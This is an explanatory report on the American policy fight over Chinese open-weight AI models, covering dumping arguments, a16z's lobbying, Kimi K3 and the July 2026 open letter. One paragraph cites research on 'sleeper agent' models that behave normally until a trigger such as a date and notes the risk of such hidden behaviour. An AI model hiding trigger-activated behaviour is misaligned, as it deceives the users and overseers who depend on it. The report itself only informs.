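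They were less careful in citing a study by a16z and OpenRouter as showing that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, so its data leave out the large number of people who use ChatGPT directly. According to Fist, people used ChatGPT 5 billion times in March 2025 and DeepSeek's chatbot a little over 800 million times.

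Ben Horowitz, a16z's other founder, was more concerned with whose values the models carry. In a podcast episode first released on 27 November 2025 and reposted the following April, he said that the US had already lost the "AI culture war" to China, according to the summary in a16z's *Ben Horowitz*. The summary calls a model's weights "encoded values" that will shape how devices interpret everything from Tiananmen Square to free speech. It also describes DeepSeek as "inside every major US company", which is hard to believe, since Lambert had found larger companies more hesitant than start-ups to adopt Chinese models.

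DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square supports Horowitz's concern, although users can retrain the model to remove a restriction they know about. Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with, because users who don't know about it have no reason to retrain the model. Fist cited an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a trigger such as a certain date. He thought the danger was small for chatbots but would grow as organisations let AI agents act on their own.

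### The ATOM Project

Lambert had been calling for an "American DeepSeek", and in August 2025 he launched a public appeal for American Truly Open Models, or ATOM. In *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, the ATOM Project asks for several American labs devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading AI chips. The signatories include Delangue of Hugging Face, Raschka and a co-founder of PyTorch.

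The appeal is mainly about research. Academics need models they can take apart and modify, and much of the new work on reinforcement learning used Alibaba's Qwen because it was strong at mathematics and code. By August 2025 American and Chinese models each had about 300 million total downloads on Hugging Face, but the Chinese total was growing faster. Over 40% of new language models on the site were adaptations of Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50% in late 2024 to 15%.

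According to a list that the ATOM Project added in November, about 20 American labs were releasing good open models, roughly as many as in China. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences.

The appeal also compares cheap Chinese models with China's history of dumping subsidised exports, though only as one concern among several. Delangue signed it, although his co-founder Wolf had objected in January to treating AI as a race between countries.

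In December 2025, a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* also called for public computing power, proposing a single national cluster of about 10,000 chips for academics, students, nonprofits and start-ups to share. The ATOM Project estimates that this is only enough for one lab to begin training leading models. Shared among so many users, the cluster could support a lot of useful research, but it probably wouldn't produce an American rival to DeepSeek.

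### a16z's investments and its argument about regulation

By April 2026 open models were central to a16z's policy agenda. Ramaswamy and Perault wanted the government to buy open-source tools, publish more of its own code and fund research on open models. They also wanted lawmakers to avoid bans, as well as rules that open developers can't follow, such as a duty to revoke a licence that is by definition permanent. In July Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini discussed a growing push to restrict open models (*Ben Horowitz*, 2026).

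The firm had a financial stake in open AI. TechCrunch reported that it was heavily invested in Databricks, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all important companies in the field, and a16z's December submission described the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. It also had influence in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner, became President Trump's senior policy adviser on AI, and Andreessen joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

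But a16z has also invested in OpenAI, which loses sales when customers switch to free models, so some of a16z's interests conflict. Most start-ups buy AI instead of building it, so they gain from low prices. Ramaswamy and Perault cited an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. Under the dumping interpretation, a similar fall in prices is the harm.

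These interests are a reason to examine a16z's explanation of why the US fell behind. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that lawmakers' hostility to open models after 2022 had probably discouraged American developers. The dates don't fit that explanation well. The ATOM Project found that Llama 3 was ahead of every Chinese open model in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed his order. California was then considering SB 1047, a bill that a16z strongly opposed. The governor vetoed the bill that year and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, yet Chinese open models then pulled further ahead.

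Lambert's simpler explanation was that American companies saw little business value in releasing open models. Fear of regulation may also have deterred some of them, but the commercial explanation fits the dates better.

Fist, Atalan and Lambert also made the case for supporting American open models, so it doesn't depend on a16z's motives. The claim that American regulation caused the lag has weaker support, and it was the most useful claim for a16z's campaign for lighter rules.

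## The dumping interpretation and the dispute over Kimi K3, 2025 to 2026

On 24 January 2025, while LeCun and Andreessen were praising R1, Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, accused DeepSeek of "economic warfare to make american ai unprofitable". Hetzner reproduced the post. Some reports wrongly credited it to Khosla's father, Vinod, an early investor in OpenAI.

Khosla thought DeepSeek was faking its low costs to make its low prices look reasonable, so that customers would switch and American companies would lose business. His claim about costs now looks weak. General formulas for estimating training compute give V3 about as many GPU hours as DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, which a company hiding a subsidy would have had good reason not to do, because any hosting company could then run the model and find out what it cost to serve.

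### Srinivasan's version

Khosla could still have been right about the purpose of the low prices. On 22 March 2025 the investor Balaji Srinivasan, a former a16z partner, posted an argument on X that doesn't need faked costs. He called it "AI overproduction", and it went roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek's release briefly took about $1 trillion off the value of American technology companies, and China noticed.
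2. China is better at exporting physical products than software.
3. It is also good at producing on such a scale that foreign competitors go bankrupt, as it was threatening to do with cars.
4. China will therefore release free models of every kind, take the profit out of AI software and make its money on hardware that uses AI.

The last step is an example of commoditizing the complement, which means making one product cheap so that buyers have more to spend on another product they use with it. Google does this by giving phone makers Android for free and earning money from searches on the phones. Srinivasan said he was inferring China's motive from public statements and didn't know whether the plan would succeed.

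Chinese companies did release many more models over the following year, as he had predicted. But they would also have done so if they were only reacting to the attention DeepSeek got. His theory also doesn't explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot, which don't make cars or robots, would pay to develop models while other Chinese companies earn the profit on hardware. Someone would have to compensate them, and the obvious candidate is the Chinese state.

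### Dumping and predatory pricing

In trade law, a company dumps a product when it charges less for exports than it charges at home. If home prices don't allow a fair comparison, governments can compare the export price with the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. They can add a duty only if the imports also injure, or threaten to injure, a domestic industry. They don't have to prove that the exporter meant to cause harm.

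Predatory pricing is a concept in competition law. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, a company suing a competitor for predatory pricing must show that the competitor charged less than its own costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later, usually by raising prices once others had left the market.

Free weights don't fit either definition well. DeepSeek doesn't charge foreigners less than Chinese users, because R1's weights are free in China too. A price of zero is also close to the cost of supplying an extra copy, though this argument is weaker because the cost of production in trade law generally includes a share of development costs. DeepSeek also can't recover its losses by raising the price of R1's weights, because the MIT licence lets people keep using and sharing the copies they have. It could close its next model, but competitors could still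 build on the last free one.

The objection about later price rises doesn't apply to Srinivasan's version, because in his account China makes its money from hardware and never has to charge for the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a claim closer to predatory pricing in a joint report that November. It called open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to increase dependence and said "the monetization phase has begun". The chairmen compared Chinese models with cheap Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought for years and which then cost billions of dollars to remove. But companies can run downloaded weights without the developer's help, and replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a phone network. Companies depend on the developer mainly for the next version.

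The definitions fit DeepSeek's paid service better than its free weights, because the company charges for every token and could be charging less than its costs. In July 2024, before R1 came out, Liang Wenfeng denied this, telling the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's principle was neither to lose money nor to make excessive profits.

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. Renting the processors would have cost $87,072, and billing every token at R1's full price would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and let people use its app and website for free. The cost figure leaves out research and salaries.

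American companies such as Fireworks and Baseten sell access to open models on their own or rented machines. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) listed them among the businesses benefiting from cheap Chinese models. They have no reason to lose money on China's behalf, so they provide some outside evidence that low prices for Chinese models can cover the cost of serving them. This doesn't show that the Chinese labs recover all their costs, because hosting companies don't pay for development.

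### How free models reduce profits

An invented example shows what a free competitor can do to a closed developer. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model and $2 serving each million tokens. If it charges $10 per million, it has $8 left to put towards development:

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{\$10 - \$2} = 125{,}000{,}000$$

It therefore recovers its development cost after selling 125 trillion tokens. Suppose someone then releases an equally good model for free, and competition among hosting companies pushes the price down by 70%, to $3 per million tokens. The closed developer now has only $1 left from each million tokens, so it must sell 1,000 trillion tokens, eight times as many, to break even. If the price falls to $2 or less, it never recovers its development cost.

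In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson explains why competition can have this effect. When buyers see no difference between products, the price settles near the running cost of the most expensive supplier they still need. Development costs don't affect that price, though they can bankrupt a supplier.

Thompson nevertheless thought the alarm about Chinese models was overblown. Demand for the best models exceeded the computing power available to run them, so OpenAI and Anthropic could charge high prices. He also thought they probably had some of the lowest costs for work of that quality. If the closed company in the example could serve its model for $1 instead of $2, it would need to sell 500 trillion tokens at the lower price, half as many as before.

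Prices have fallen sharply for some smaller models. Shao and Graylin (2026) reported in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which scored one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index, still cost 60% less per task.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why the competitor released its model. If an American university had released it to help researchers, the closed company would have lost just as much. Lost profits therefore can't show whether DeepSeek was sharing its research or waging economic warfare.

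In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, Peter Burns uses timing to support the economic warfare interpretation. He accepts that AI might become a low-margin business anyway, but argues that if margins fell in 2032, American labs would have had time to earn back their investments, whereas a fall now would come in the middle of the construction boom. The timing makes the harm more serious, but it doesn't reveal a motive, because an ordinary competitor also wants to enter a profitable market as soon as it can.

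### Why Chinese labs release their weights

In his 2024 interview, Liang said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's knowledge. He described open source as more cultural than commercial, and said that sharing work earned a company respect. The interview took place six months before R1, so he wasn't answering Khosla. His statements are still weak evidence of his motives, since he would have been unlikely to announce a plan to damage American companies.

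A shortage of chips is a more practical reason for releasing the weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within days because it had run out of computing capacity. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that releasing the weights lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Customers can then use K3 through other companies, while Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access. Chan thought US chip controls made this strategy more attractive but didn't fully explain it.

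Shao and Graylin go further and say Chinese openness came from private companies adapting to chip controls, not from "some grand strategy". That explains the free weights better than it explains the low prices, because a company too short of chips to serve all its customers would normally charge more.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that the Chinese government subsidized the use of models and that three regions had offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. It also found that local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou had each invested millions in open-source AI.

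The electricity discount probably makes only a small difference to the costs of a Chinese lab using Nvidia chips, though Burns treats the change as drastic. An H800 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 15 cents an hour, while DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour. Halving the electricity bill would save about 4% of that rent. The discount matters more for Chinese chips, which generally need more electricity for the same work.

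Luong calls it an "open question" whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. China's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms five years before ChatGPT, so the policy can't have started as an attack on OpenAI's profits. Its aims included wider use of AI and less dependence on foreign technology.

Other parts of Luong's account support Srinivasan. Cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers adopt AI, and their machines then produce data for training better models. China could gain from this even if no lab made money from its weights.

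The best evidence of political influence is Alibaba's reversal on releasing model weights. Earlier in 2026, the company had stopped releasing the weights of its most powerful models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in AI. Days later, Alibaba launched a preview of Qwen3.8 Max and said it would release the weights. Thompson suspected that the speech prompted the reversal, and Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* reported that Chinese labs were following Xi's lead "even when it costs them".

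But K3 had come out that same week, so Alibaba may have been responding to a competitor. Alibaba's earlier retreat also shows that Beijing had not been forcing every lab to release its best models. If Xi did change Alibaba's mind, his speech does not make clear whether he wanted to hurt American labs or help Chinese manufacturers. Thompson thought he wanted both.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

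K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. On Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. Shares in American chip companies fell, as they had after R1. But Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) pointed out that running the full model takes a cluster of Nvidia processors costing several million dollars. If so, free Chinese software benefits American hardware makers.

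K3's price also makes it a poor example of dumping. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 reportedly uses many more tokens to do the same work, and Thompson thought this cancelled out the price difference. By contrast, R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1.

The release nevertheless revived proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and the White House had considered making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who opposed heavy regulation stopped these plans, but some of those officials, including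 Sriram Krishnan, had since left.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that K3 seemed very good but that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". He also called open source "decelerationist", meaning it would slow AI down. The worked example shows how that could happen. If free models keep prices close to the cost of serving them, private investors may stop paying for development, and governments may have to take over. But investors were still interested in Moonshot, which was in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation despite giving its best model away.

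Ball didn't expect a ban. He wrote that the government could have agencies issue vague guidance, creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies using Chinese models. Weber and Renbarger were unsure whether he was predicting this or recommending it. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

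Martin Casado of a16z more usefully distinguished dumping from open source, pointing out that a country can "subsidize and dump" without open source. It could pay a company to sell access to a closed model below cost, and American labs would lose customers in the same way. A lab can also release weights without a subsidy, as a university might. If subsidized prices are the problem, the government should look at what Chinese companies charge and who covers their losses. A ban on open weights would not cover a subsidized closed service, and it would stop an American hospital from running an open model on its own machines.

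His colleague Ben Horowitz defended open models more broadly in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026), a podcast episode with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini. He called open models critical for security, innovation and competition. Hugging Face had just strengthened the security argument by using a Chinese model to investigate the July attack.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, Hugging Face and Meta. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and by 3 August the total had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

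The letter's signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying "frontier-model prices for every task", while keeping control of their data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers can't recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. They also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for targeted action against unlawful copying without restricting ordinary distillation.

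The letter never mentions China, subsidies or dumping, although a Chinese model had prompted it. It argues for open weights in general and does not answer Khosla's accusation. Many signatories also stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the processors that the models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Commoditizing the complement is therefore a good strategy for American hardware companies as well as Chinese ones.

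Anthropic did not sign. Some critics thought it wanted a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement published by Anthropic: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

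Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He wrote that it was "irrelevant" whether such models had open weights. He also worried about attacks using open models, because it is hard to add safeguards or monitor use once the weights are released. Banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't prevent such attacks, he argued, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

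He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and gives defenders an advantage over attackers. He thought the reverse was "at least as likely". A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. He proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
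- deter industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei did not accuse China of dumping or ask for protection from low prices. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic still had a direct commercial grievance, since the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Restrictions on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But OpenAI, which loses sales to free models too, signed the letter, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal to sign.

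### What Washington has decided

The Trump administration did not ban Chinese models. Senior officials debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

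Congress has considered narrower limits. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models made by ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department. It would also cover models substantially derived from those models, so an American company couldn't avoid the rule by retraining and renaming a Chinese model.

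The administration has acted most firmly on chips, as Amodei wanted. In November it issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American processors, which Chinese labs had been able to rent abroad, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rules could slow the next free Chinese model, but they would also leave Chinese labs with less capacity to serve customers themselves, and limited capacity is one of their reasons for releasing weights.
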